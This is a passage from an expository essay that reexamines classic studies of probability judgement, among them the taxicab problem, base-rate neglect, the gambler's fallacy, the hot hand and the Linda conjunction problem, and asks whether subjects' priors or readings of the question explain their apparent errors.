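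This argument is a good objection to 0.41, but it only weakly supports 0.80. Bayes' rule gives 0.80 only if the subject thought blue and green were equally likely before the witness spoke, which means believing that blue cabs have almost six times the accident rate of green cabs. Someone with no idea which company is worse should give an answer between 0.41 and 0.80. For example, suppose blue cabs are equally likely to have three times the accident rate of green cabs or a third of it, and the city has the same number of accidents in either case. The prior probability that the cab was blue is then 0.20, and the posterior is 0.50.

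Two variants of the problem also give some evidence about what the subjects believed. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness's report, almost everyone answered 0.15, so people were willing to treat the cab as a random one from the city. Maya Bar-Hillel replaced the witness's report with the information that the cab had an intercom, a device four times as common in one company's cabs as in the other's. The median answer was 0.48, so people took the base rate into account here too. Levi's objection applies equally to the intercom and the witness, so it probably does not explain why people neglected the base rate only with the witness.

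Another version fits his objection better. Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that the companies were about equal in size, but that green cabs were involved in 85 per cent of cab accidents. The median answer was 0.60. They call this base rate "causal", because it suggests that the green company's drivers are reckless, and the share of cabs in the city "incidental". They think the right answer is 0.41 in both cases, so they regard the difference in people's answers as a fact about psychology. But people also had a good reason to give the accident figure more weight, because the calculation requires it and the share of cabs in the city is only a substitute.

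In a blog post, *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs*, the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that neither version of the taxicab problem is fully specified. Both rely on unstated assumptions of independence or random sampling, and the two wordings may lead people to imagine different ways in which those assumptions fail. One reader accepted this but saw no good reason to think it explained people's answers. The answers alone cannot settle the matter. Okasha (2001) argues in *Bayes, Levi, and the taxicabs* that a response to the problem does not show whether someone reasoned in accordance with Bayesian principles. An answer of 0.80 could come from applying Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.50 or from ignoring everything but the witness.

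### Why a base rate need not be a prior

Mandel (2014) points out in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* that the usual account of base-rate neglect oddly implies that people ignore their own prior. Researchers conclude that people ignore the base rate, but also assume that the base rate is their prior. A person's prior depends on everything they know before the new evidence arrives, and researchers rarely ask subjects what their prior is.

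Mandel's main example is a breast cancer problem. Of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening, 1 per cent have the disease. A mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by about 8, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.078. Most of the physicians David Eddy questioned answered between 0.70 and 0.80.

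Mandel argues that if the patient is a real woman with several known risk factors, the base rate for all women her age is too low to be her prior. With a prior of 10 per cent, for instance, the same positive result gives a posterior of 0.48. But the physicians' answers would be right only if the prior were between 22 and 32 per cent, which is unreasonably high for a woman described only as a 40-year-old at a routine screening. Mandel thinks that many people confuse the probability of cancer given a positive test with the probability of a positive test given cancer, which is 0.80. More people answer correctly when the problem gives the same facts in natural frequencies, as counts of women.

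Doctors may also have learned priors that suit their usual patients. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, notes that people usually see a doctor because they have symptoms, so patients are not a random sample of the population. He was discussing a question that researchers put to 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School: if a disease affects one person in 1,000 and 5 per cent of healthy people test positive, how likely is someone with a positive result to have it? Almost half answered 95 per cent, which is correct if the person had a 50 per cent chance of having the disease before the test. For a random member of the population, the answer is 2 per cent. They were told to assume that they knew nothing about the person's symptoms, so a prior learned in the clinic would not apply, even if it explains their answer.

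In other experiments the subjects had less information. Icek Ajzen asked people how likely a student was to have passed an exam. Some read either that 75 per cent of the class had passed or that 75 per cent had failed, and their answers differed by 34 percentage points on average between the two versions. Others read about a psychologist who had deliberately interviewed a group in which 75 per cent had passed, or 75 per cent had failed, and their answers differed by only 12 points. Tversky and Kahneman write that both kinds of base rate should have had roughly the same effect. That is true if the student was drawn at random from the psychologist's group, but Gigerenzer points out that Ajzen gave no information about how he had selected the people described.

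### Engineers, lawyers and an urn

In their experiment with engineers and lawyers, Kahneman and Tversky told subjects that the descriptions were selected at random from a set of 100, but the researchers had made them up. "Jack" was written to fit the stereotype of an engineer, a careful, conservative man who enjoyed carpentry and mathematical puzzles. "Dick" was able and well liked, which should have given no clue to his job. Subjects told that 30 of the 100 were engineers should therefore have put Dick's chance of being one near 30 per cent, and those told 70 should have put it near 70 per cent, but the median in both groups was 50 per cent.

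Gigerenzer doubts that the single word "random" was enough to make people treat the descriptions as a random sample. In everyday life, the people whose jobs we guess have rarely been chosen at random. He gives the example of a television show on which a panel guesses contestants' jobs. Panellists who started with the most common jobs would do badly, because the producers do not pick contestants at random.

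Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, tested whether people would use the base rate if they could see the random draw. They asked 97 students at the University of Constance to judge six descriptions, including Jack and Dick. About half the students read the original instructions. The others saw ten sheets of paper, with three or seven marked E for engineer and the rest L for lawyer. The experimenter folded the sheets and shook them in an urn, and the student drew one and read the description on it without seeing the letter.

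This procedure also involved deception. The researchers put the same description on every sheet in an urn so that everyone would judge the same six people. The description therefore gave no information about the letter on the back, and the true chance of an E was exactly the base rate. The researchers were right not to score the students against that figure, because the students could not have known about the deception.

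The table shows how many percentage points higher the students rated the probability that a person was an engineer when the base rate was 70 per cent rather than 30. For the bottom row, the researchers used the students' own judgements to calculate roughly how large the difference should have been under Bayes' rule.

| Condition | Average of six descriptions | Dick |
|---|---|---|
| Students read that the draw was random | 9.8 | 1.2 |
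| Students drew the descriptions themselves | 17.3 | 17.8 |
| Bayes' rule | about 28 | about 32 |

Students neglected base rates less when they drew the descriptions themselves, but Gigerenzer's later statement that drawing made the neglect "disappear" is too strong. Their answers still fell 10 points short of Bayes' rule on average, compared with 18 points when they only read about the draw. The share who said they had judged only by resemblance to an engineer or lawyer fell from 26 to 14 per cent. But in both conditions the largest group, about 41 per cent, said they had considered the base rate only if the description did not settle the matter.

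Kahneman and Tversky's original finding, an average difference of 5 points between the groups, may also have looked more dramatic because their descriptions were so stereotyped. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that the base rate matters little when a description is very strong. If engineers are much more likely than lawyers to fit a description (0.95 against 0.03), the posterior is 0.99 with the high base rate and 0.93 with the low one. For a weaker description (0.7 against 0.4), the posteriors are 0.80 and 0.43. This cannot explain the result for Dick, whose description was supposed to be useless. But other researchers who used Dick's description found gaps between the groups ranging from zero to 37 points. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that people neglect the base rate for Dick when they have already judged someone like Jack. In their own data only four people in each condition read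 about Dick first, so this is still a guess.

They also tried a problem more familiar to German football fans, who know that some teams win more often than others and revise their expectations during a match. The researchers told students how many of its 34 games a team had won in a season, for example 10, and gave the half-time score of a game picked at random from that season. The students judged how likely the team was to have won that game. This time their answers were indistinguishable from what Bayes' rule predicts. The researchers did not say how informative a half-time lead is, so they tested whether the pattern of answers fitted Bayes' rule, not whether each answer was correct.

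In their 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky accepted that people sometimes use a stated base rate much more than their original subjects had, but denied that random sampling eliminated the neglect, because people still tended to give the base rate too little weight. The urn experiment is consistent with this. It also supports Gigerenzer's view that some of the original neglect arose because subjects doubted whether the base rate applied or didn't notice that it did. Neither side had asked the subjects what they believed before they read a description.

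### Measuring the priors

Fang, Carp and Shapira (2011), in *Prior Divergence*, asked subjects about their prior beliefs, using a well-known problem about buying a company. The company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, depending on the results of an oil exploration project, and 50 per cent more to the bidder. The owner knows the value, so an offer will succeed only if the company is worth less than the bid. If all values are equally likely, a bid of $60 succeeds only when the value is between $0 and $60, or $30 on average. The shares are then worth an average of $45 to the bidder, who has paid $60. The bidder loses a quarter of the price on average whatever the bid, so the normative answer is to bid nothing. In most earlier studies, people bid between $50 and $75.

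Fang and colleagues asked 79 business students to assign probabilities to the possible values, in steps of $10, before making an offer. Thirty-four of them read an underlined sentence saying that all values were equally likely, but only 16 of these students assigned equal probabilities. Of the 45 who did not see the sentence, 16 did.

The students' bids reflected their priors. Those who thought high values were more likely bid about $71 on average, those who thought all values were equally likely bid $58, and those who thought low values were more likely bid about $36. Some priors justify a bid. If the probability of a value rises in direct proportion to the value, the company is worth two-thirds of the bid on average when an offer succeeds, so the bidder breaks even at any price after the 50 per cent gain. If the probability rises more steeply, a bid can be profitable.

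Fang and colleagues' most striking figures overstate how much the priors explain, because they rely on an "implied optimal" bid calculated from each student's actual bid. To calculate it, they removed all values above the bid from the student's prior, averaged the rest and added 50 per cent. The implied optimum accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in actual bids, and the average overbid was about $4 when measured against it, compared with $57 against the normative answer. But if two students consider all values equally likely, and one bids $80 and the other $40, their implied optima are $60 and $30, even though both should have bid nothing by their own priors. The comparison of actual bids is better evidence that priors matter, but it also shows that different priors were not the whole problem, since the 32 students with the experimenters' prior still bid $58.

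The other experiment avoids this circularity. Fang and colleagues asked 77 students to choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. The students also drew the distribution of choices they expected from a class of 100. Two-thirds of the average they expected was 28, and the average number they chose was 33. Among the 58 who expected mostly low numbers, the correlation between these two figures was 0.60, so their choices were related to their beliefs, but far from perfectly.

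The normative answer to this game is zero. Nobody should choose more than 67, because that is two-thirds of the highest possible average. If everyone realises this, nobody should choose more than two-thirds of 67, and so on down to zero. But a student who chose zero would have done badly, because the winning number was 22. Zero is the best choice only for someone who expects everyone else to reason all the way to zero, and these students were right not to expect that. They still overestimated what the others would choose. In a repeated version with 44 new students, who learned the average and the winning number after each round, the average choice fell from 27 to 7 in three rounds, and the students' expectations fell with it.

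Fang and colleagues argue that experimenters can predict people's answers better by measuring their priors than by assuming them. They do not claim that those priors make the answers correct. Measuring priors can also separate two kinds of mistake, as the company experiment shows. A student who expects high values may be wrong about the company, whereas one who considers all values equally likely and still bids $58 has failed to think through what it means for the owner to accept.

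### Prizes without probabilities

In many everyday decisions nobody states a probability, so people have to rely on what they know about similar situations. In 2014 the psychologists Timothy Pleskac and Ralph Hertwig found that large prizes were usually improbable in settings such as roulette and horse racing. In gambling, this is because the seller needs to make a profit. If a ticket costs €2 and the prize is €100, the seller makes a profit only if fewer than one ticket in fifty wins. In a fair game, the probability of winning equals the price divided by the prize.

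Pleskac and Hertwig then described gambles to people without giving the chance of winning. The larger the prize, the less likely people thought they were to win it. This matters for scoring because a common way to handle an unknown probability is to treat winning and losing as equally likely. By that standard, the €2 ticket is worth €50, and anyone who refuses it seems to have an irrational fear of the unknown. If the prior comes from real lotteries, the ticket is worth €2 at most and refusing it is sensible.

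If an experimenter offers gambles in which large prizes are common, a habit learned from lotteries will mislead people. In 2018, Christina Leuker and colleagues tested whether people can learn a different rule. In three experiments with 352 participants, some people saw gambles in which larger prizes were less likely, some saw gambles in which larger prizes were more likely, and some saw gambles in which prizes and probabilities were unrelated. When they later faced gambles with missing probabilities, people often relied on the relationship they had just seen. Those who had learned that large prizes were improbable tended to take the uncertain gamble over a smaller sure payment when the prize was low but not when it was high. Those who had learned the opposite showed the reverse pattern. We would expect these results if people take their priors from experience rather than having a fixed dislike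 of unknown chances.

In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow at once or wait for an adult to come back with a second. A child who doubts that the adult will bring the second has little reason to wait, though psychologists have usually treated waiting as a sign of self-control. In 2013 Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin tested the effect of such doubt with 28 children aged three to five. Before the marshmallow test, an adult promised each child better art materials and then better stickers. The adult brought them to half the children and came back to the other half with an apology instead. The children who had received what the adult promised waited 12 minutes on average for the second marshmallow, and 9 of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. The other children waited 3 minutes on average, and only 1 of the 14 lasted to the end.

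With 14 children in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also measured how long the children waited, not what they expected, and children who had been let down twice may have been too upset to wait. A 2016 study by Laura Michaelson and Yuko Munakata, which was not an exact replication, makes this explanation less likely. Their preschoolers only watched an adult treat another person in a trustworthy or untrustworthy way, and those who saw the untrustworthy adult still waited less.

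## How the evidence arose: reliability, independence and runs of luck

Two people with the same prior can see the same evidence and reach different posteriors because they disagree about how the evidence arose. Ten glowing reviews of a restaurant are much stronger evidence that it is good if ten strangers wrote them than if the owner's cousin wrote them all. In an experiment, the researcher has to make assumptions about how the evidence arose to calculate the likelihoods. Researchers usually assume that each observation is accurate and independent of the others, and that the process producing the observations stays the same. People may be used to evidence that meets none of these conditions.

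### Chips from a bag

All three assumptions were true in Edwards's experiments with two bags of poker chips, where a sample of eight red chips and four blue ones gave a posterior of 0.97 for the mostly red bag. People revise their opinions much less than this, a tendency psychologists call conservatism. In his 1968 chapter *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards estimated that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as a single observation should. For this sample, his estimate implies an answer between 0.66 and 0.84. He thought people understand what each chip means but fail to combine the evidence properly. Other psychologists suggested that people misjudge the individual chips or avoid the ends of the probability scale.

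Winkler and Murphy (1973), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, proposed that conservatism might be a product of the laboratory. Drawing chips from a bag is simple, but few people have any experience of it, so they may treat it partly like situations they know. There, a second piece of evidence often repeats the first, as when two newspapers print the same agency report. If every second chip merely repeated the colour of the one before, the 12 chips would count as only six, four red and two blue, and the posterior would be 0.84. Everyday evidence can also be wrong. If an assistant called out the colours and was right only 80 per cent of the time, the same 12 reports would give a posterior of 0.88. Someone who made either allowance when judging real chips would therefore look conservative.

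Some of the evidence supports this explanation. When two psychologists replaced the chips with the heights of men and women, which everyone knows something about, people were only about half as conservative. Training also reduced conservatism, as it would if conservatism were a habit that people could drop once they understood the task. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found less conservatism when each observation was weaker evidence, and other researchers found that people revised too much when the evidence was very weak. People would show this pattern if they were used to modest evidence and treated all evidence as modest.

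Other results are less favourable. If people thought the chips were unreliable, they should underrate even a single chip, but Edwards believed that they understood single chips well. Redundancy fits his account better, since it matters only when people combine observations. But it should matter more after several chips than after one or two, whereas Phillips and Edwards found that conservatism stayed constant as the amount of data increased. A third version of the explanation is that people expect conditions to change, so that earlier chips are weaker evidence of the bag's present contents. One experiment appeared to refute this, but Winkler and Murphy replied that it was too artificial to settle the question. The same objection applies equally to most of the evidence on their own side.

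The answer of 0.84 is still wrong for the bags, because the experimenter has told the subjects how the draws work. Winkler and Murphy claim that the habit behind the answer may be sound elsewhere, but they explain that this is hard to prove. Everyone can agree on a statistical model for a bag of chips, but a realistic forecast may have several reasonable models, and so no single normative answer. Researchers can then show that one method of judgement leads to smaller revisions than another, but not which method is closer to the optimum.

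### Doubting a stated probability

In many experiments on risky choice, the researcher tells people the probabilities. People still act as if small probabilities were larger than stated and large ones smaller. A graph of the weight people give to each stated probability is therefore shaped like a reversed S. This curve is central to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles.

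Martins (2006), in *Probability biases as Bayesian inference*, suggests that people treat a stated probability as evidence rather than as a fact. Outside the laboratory, "10 per cent" usually comes from someone's count of past cases, and the count may have been small. A cautious listener should combine it with a prior. If the event occurred in *s* of *n* cases, a standard Bayesian estimate of its probability is

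estimate = (*s* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*)

The prior has the same effect as adding *a* cases in which the event occurred and *b* in which it did not. If all probabilities seemed equally likely beforehand, *a* and *b* are both 1. Listeners rarely know *n*, so Martins supposes that they imagine a sample just large enough to contain one case of the rarer outcome. They then hear "10 per cent" as one case in ten and estimate 2/12, or 17 per cent. "90 per cent" becomes 83 per cent, "1 per cent" becomes almost 2 per cent, and "50 per cent" stays the same. These estimates give roughly the right curve.

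The model predicts that people's weights will match the stated probability at one-half, but in experiments they match at about one-third. Martins therefore gave his listeners a more pessimistic prior, because someone who offers a bet may describe it too favourably. The curve was still not steep enough near 0 and 1, so he let the imagined sample grow more slowly as the stated probability became more extreme. These changes are reasonable, but he made them to match known results, and he says he designed the theory to agree with the observed biases. The fact that it reproduces the curve is therefore weak evidence that people reason this way.

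Martins applies the same idea to independence. In a 1979 study, people estimated the chance of a particular result in a two-stage lottery with even chances at each stage. The right answer is 25 per cent, but the average answer was 45 per cent. Suppose that someone knows only that the chance of success, *p*, is the same at both stages, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of two successes is then the average of *p*², which is one-third. It is higher than 25 per cent because a success at the first stage makes higher values of *p* more likely, but it is still well short of 45 per cent. Martins suggests that people may also expect events to be linked, as they often are in nature. For example, a predator seen at the river an hour ago may still be there. He accepts that the answers are errors under laboratory conditions, where the probabilities are exact.

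Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, place the uncertainty in the person's mind rather than in the source of the number. In their model, the brain registers a probability as a noisy signal, and the person's estimate is the mean of the posterior, given that signal and a prior. Three things can distort the estimate: errors near 0 or 1 have more room to go inwards than outwards, estimates shift away from the parts of the scale that the brain registers most precisely, and they shift towards values that the prior makes likely.

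The shift away from precision is the least intuitive of these effects. Suppose the brain registers odds on a logarithmic scale, which separates 1 per cent from 2 per cent much more clearly than 50 per cent from 51. If the true value is 5 per cent, noise that moves it one unit up the scale gives 12.5 per cent, and noise that moves it one unit down gives 1.9 per cent. These average 7.2 per cent, so random noise alone makes a small probability look larger. Tong and colleagues show mathematically that the reversed S requires greater precision near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Their model did not assume this pattern, but they found it in data from 86 people judging the proportion of coloured dots, 75 people pricing gambles and 153 people choosing between gambles.

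To test the role of the prior, the researchers asked 26 new subjects to judge proportions of dots that clustered around two values, one below 50 per cent and the other equally far above it. If people learn which proportions are common and use them as a prior, they should err towards the nearer peak, and the subjects did. A rival model in which people have only one anchor point cannot produce this pattern. Another rival, in which people become more precise about the values they see most often, predicts errors away from the peaks. The subjects' precision remained greatest near 0 and 100 per cent, which suggests that a person's prior can change within one session while the way the brain registers probabilities stays the same.

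This is better evidence than a curve fitted to old results, because the researchers changed the environment and the errors changed as predicted. But the subjects were judging dots, and leaning towards common values is a good policy when people are unsure what they have seen. Someone who reads "10 per cent" has nothing to estimate. The model also fits the data on gambles, but the experiment did not test whether people's choices change when the stated probabilities cluster differently. Even if the brain makes the best use of a noisy signal, a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning is still worth less than one with a 17 per cent chance of the same prize.

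### Three heads and the next toss

After a coin has landed heads several times in a row, many people expect tails. This is the gambler's fallacy, and judges, loan officers and baseball umpires seem to make a similar mistake at work. People make a related error about whole sequences. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky asked people how many families in a city had six children in a given order of boys (B) and girls (G). People thought GBGBBG was more common than BBBGGG and much more common than BGBBBB. If each birth is independent and boys and girls are equally likely, all three orders are equally common.

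Expecting a reversal after a run is correct for some everyday processes. If an urn holds ten red beads and ten green ones, and someone draws four reds without putting them back, the chance that the next bead is green rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. The same is true of cards dealt from a pack. A person who expects a reversal from a coin is misapplying a rule that works for many other things.

Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, offered a subtler defence, which applies even to coins. Four tosses of a fair coin can produce 16 equally likely sequences. Three heads in a row (HHH) appear in three of them: HHHH, HHHT and THHH. Two heads followed by a tail (HHT) appear in four: HHHT, HHTH, HHTT and THHT. The two patterns are equally likely at any given position, so each occurs four times across the 16 sequences. But runs of heads can overlap, so HHH occurs twice in HHHH and therefore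 appears in fewer sequences. Someone who watches a coin for a limited time is thus more likely to see HHT at least once than HHH. On average, HHT takes 8 tosses to appear and HHH takes 14.

In 20 coin tosses, the chance of seeing four heads in a row at least once is about 50 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for three heads followed by a tail. Gigerenzer (2018) turns this difference into a bet in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*. You toss a coin 20 times, and he pays you $100 if HHHH appears, while you pay him $100 if HHHT appears. Anyone who accepts because they believe the patterns are equally likely will lose about $25 a game on average. Gigerenzer concludes that people's intuitions are finely tuned to the statistics of small samples.

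The argument justifies the belief that a streak is less likely to turn up than a mixed pattern if the question is about a longer run of tosses. It does not justify the gambler's fallacy itself, as Gigerenzer accepts. Once three heads have fallen, the next toss is equally likely to complete HHHH or HHHT. Nor does the argument make people's answers about families correct, because a pattern of six births can occur in only one position in a family of exactly six children. At most, people may have carried over a belief that was true of the sequences they had seen. After three other psychologists criticised Hahn and Warren's treatment of the gambler's fallacy, *Why three heads are a better bet than four* (Hahn and Warren, 2010) made the modest claim that their argument showed the fallacy was "less gross an error" than it might seem.

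If people's beliefs come from real differences in how often patterns appear, they should do well when asked directly about those differences. Reimers, Donkin and Le Pelley (2018), in *Perceptions of randomness in binary sequences*, asked 149 people to rate the chance that a given string of four, five or six results would appear at least once in a longer series of coin tosses. The ratings were almost unrelated to the true chances. People correctly rated streaks such as HHHH as the least likely to appear, but they often got the order of other strings backwards. For example, they rated HHHT below HHTH, though HHHT is more likely. Their ratings depended on whether a string looked random, meaning that it had similar numbers of heads and tails, switched often between them and was hard to summarise. Combinations of these features explained between 92 and 98 per cent of the variation in average ratings.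 Two further experiments, in which people earned money for good choices, gave similar results.

Hahn and Warren had expected people to notice only large differences between strings, and many of the differences in the experiment were small. Reimers and colleagues replied that this defence cannot be tested until someone specifies how large a difference has to be for people to notice it. But they left open the possibility that people prefer random-looking strings because the preference works reasonably well in ordinary experience.

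There is some evidence that experience matters. Farmer, Warren and Hahn, in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, showed people the same 200 random outcomes in chunks of 100, 10 or 5. Afterwards, the groups differed in how they judged and produced random sequences, in the way that Hahn and Warren's account predicted. Together, the two studies suggest that people learn from short sequences roughly what chance looks like, but not how likely each pattern is, so "finely tuned" is too generous a description.

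### The hot hand

People make the opposite prediction about athletes. Many basketball players and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just scored several times is more likely than usual to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with 26 players at Cornell University, each of whom took 100 shots from a fixed distance with no defenders. They reasoned that if there was no hot hand, a player should shoot no better after a run of hits than after a run of misses. Only one player showed a significant difference, which could easily have been chance, and they concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

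The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a mistake in this comparison and published the finding in full in 2018. The mistake appears even in three tosses of a fair coin. For each of the eight possible sequences, the table shows what share of the tosses that follow a head are also heads.

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share of these that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 1 |
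| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | none to count |
| TTT | 0 | none to count |

The average of the six shares is 2.5/6, or 5/12, which is less than one-half even though the coin is fair and four of the eight tosses that follow a head are heads. The bias comes from calculating a share for each sequence and then averaging the shares. HHH has two tosses that follow a head, both heads, but it counts no more in the average than THT, which has only one, a tail. Heads that follow heads tend to bunch together in a few sequences, so weighting every sequence equally makes them seem rarer than they are.

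Gilovich and his colleagues calculated a share for each player in the same way. The bias is smaller in 100 shots than in three tosses, but it does not disappear. For a player who makes half of all shots at random, Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that the bias makes the expected share of hits about 46 per cent after three hits in a row and about 54 per cent after three misses in a row. Chance therefore predicts that this player will do about 8 points worse after hits than after misses, so a player who does equally well after both has done relatively better after hits than chance predicts.

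When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this in the original data, they found evidence for the hot hand instead of against it. The players and coaches who had refused to believe the research were right that the hot hand exists. Gigerenzer reports that a substantial number of the players in the data showed a pattern consistent with a hot hand, and that the average effect was 11 percentage points. That is about the difference between an average three-point shooter in the NBA, the American professional league, and the very best.

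People who believed in the hot hand were not necessarily right about how strong it is, or about when a player has it. Only about 12 of a player's 100 shots would normally follow three hits in a row, too few to tell which individuals were hot. The shots also came from a controlled test, whereas in a match defenders can mark a player who is scoring, and the player may attempt harder shots. A coach who believed that a hot player was certain to score would still be badly wrong. But once corrected, these data do not show that belief in the hot hand is an illusion.

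A player can gain confidence or find a rhythm, and a coin cannot, so it is not inconsistent to expect a player's streak to continue and a coin's to end, although some psychologists have seen a contradiction in this. The mistake in the gambler's fallacy is to assume that past tosses affect the next one. The original study of the hot hand made a different kind of mistake. It described the process correctly but miscalculated what that process would produce in a finite sample.

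### Guessing the next light

In another classic experiment, people repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on next. The left light comes on 70 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent, in random order. Many people guess left about 70 per cent of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who does this will be right in 58 per cent of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70 per cent for someone who always guesses left.

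Always guessing left is best only if the order is random. Suppose the lights follow a repeating cycle of ten, with seven lefts and three rights. A person who learns the cycle will guess left 70 per cent of the time and be right every time. Matching can therefore be a sign that someone is looking for a pattern, and a person who always guesses left will never benefit from one. In 2008 the psychologists Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler found that people who matched when there was no pattern were more likely to find one when it existed.

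Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how likely a pattern is and how long the task will last. Suppose someone matches for 50 trials, by which time they will have found any pattern there is. If they find one, they get everything right from then on. If not, they switch to always guessing left. Over 100 trials, this plan beats always guessing left only if the chance of a pattern is above 40 per cent. Over 1,000 trials, a chance of just over 2 per cent is enough. If there is no pattern, the search loses six correct guesses in either case, but the longer task leaves many more trials in which to use a pattern once it is found.

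This is a good reason to begin by matching, because few things that people try to predict in ordinary life are completely random. It becomes a poor reason after hundreds of trials in which they find no pattern, and it doesn't apply to someone who believes an experimenter's statement that the order is random.

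## When subjects answer a different question: Linda, framing and the card task

In the 1990s, the economists Douglas Dyer and John Kagel ran experimental auctions with executives from the construction industry. When several firms bid for the same contract, the lowest bid often comes from the firm that has underestimated the cost most badly, so the winner may lose money. Economists call this the winner's curse, and many of the executives fell victim to it in the experiment. But Hertwig and Ortmann point out in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy* that a real builder who wins with a ruinous bid can apparently get out of the contract by claiming an arithmetic error. The executives may have bid as if they had this way out, which would be sensible in their industry, but the experiment didn't offer it.

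In other experiments, the subject reasonably interprets the wording differently from the experimenter, and so answers a different question from the one being scored. This defence of the subject's answer is easy to make, because almost any strange answer is correct for some question. To be convincing, it has to explain why people would interpret the task that way. It also predicts that they will answer differently once the wording rules out that interpretation.

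### Linda the bank teller

The most disputed case comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Subjects read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Subjects then ranked eight statements about her by probability. One described her as a bank teller, and another as both a bank teller and an active feminist.

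The normative answer comes from the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. If she has a 5 per cent chance of being a bank teller, and an 80 per cent chance of being a feminist if she is one, she has a 4 per cent chance of being both. Other numbers could not reverse the order. Objections about the subject's prior, which count against 0.41 as the right answer in the taxicab problem, therefore do not apply here.

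Of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89 per cent ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. So did 85 per cent of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge by representativeness, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. When other students ranked the statements by how well Linda fitted each one, their average ranks had a correlation of 0.98 with the average ranks for probability.

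### What "probable" might mean

The conjunction rule lets people compare the two statements without reading the description of Linda. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, think this is why people don't apply the rule. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to say only what is relevant. Someone who has just read a paragraph about Linda will therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the paragraph relevant. Dictionaries offer several, such as "plausible", "credible" and "supported by the present evidence". Linda may well be more plausible as a feminist bank teller than as a bank teller.

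Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested how people understood the word "probability" by having 18 students at Munich rank the statements and then explain the task to an imaginary foreigner who did not know the German word for it. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule. The students produced 39 paraphrases, of which only 7 were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

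This is weaker support than it looks. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", and the answer is still wrong on that reading, because if Linda could be a feminist bank teller, she could be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman had already pointed out that the conjunction rule also holds in formal theories of possibility and of rational belief, so the answer is defensible only if the subject took "probable" to mean something like "plausible as a story". People who judged by resemblance might also choose such words afterwards to describe what they had done.

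A second study tested the explanation more directly. If people read "probable" loosely to give the description a purpose, they should stop doing so once an earlier question has given it one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer therefore asked some students how typical Linda was of each category before asking how probable each statement was. The share who broke the rule fell from 88 to 59 per cent. Among students who thought aloud, it fell from 82 to 27 per cent, and the researchers could not explain why this fall was larger. Thinking aloud made little difference without the typicality question. Each group had only 22 to 24 students, but the effect is large.

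People also do much better when they estimate frequencies. When students in two studies estimated how many of 200 women fitting Linda's description were bank tellers, and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists, none of 20 broke the rule in one study and 3 of 23 did in the other. Tversky and Kahneman had found this effect themselves with a question about heart attacks. When they asked for percentages of the men in a survey, 65 per cent of people thought that more men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at all. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made the error.

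Counts help in Bayesian problems partly by simplifying the arithmetic, but this problem has no arithmetic to simplify. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counts help here because picturing 100 individuals makes it easy to see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that they help because "how many" can only have a mathematical meaning. When they kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that one chosen at random was a bank teller, 67 per cent of students broke the rule. When they asked for frequencies without saying how many women there were, only 16 per cent did. The wording of the question therefore mattered more than whether the group's size was given. But Hertwig and Gigerenzer also estimate that almost half of the usual gap between the two versions arises because people give numbers in one and rankings in the other, which has nothing to do with what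 "probable" means.

Subjects may also misread "Linda is a bank teller". Next to a statement that she is a feminist bank teller, it may seem to imply that she is not a feminist. On that reading, the popular answer breaks no rule, and it is correct if Linda is more likely than not to be a feminist given that she is a bank teller. In 1991 the psychologists Donelson Dulany and Denis Hilton asked 61 people how they had understood the statement. About half had broken the rule, but only 26 per cent had both broken it and understood the statement as the experimenters intended.

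### Closing the loopholes

Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated some of these objections. They made what they described as "increasingly desperate" attempts to get people to see the rule. The table shows how many people still favoured the feminist bank teller. The subjects in every row except the last were undergraduates without training in statistics.

| Version of the problem | People | Percentage favouring "bank teller and feminist" |
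|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85 |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82 |
| Same scale, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57 |
| Choose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 | 56 |
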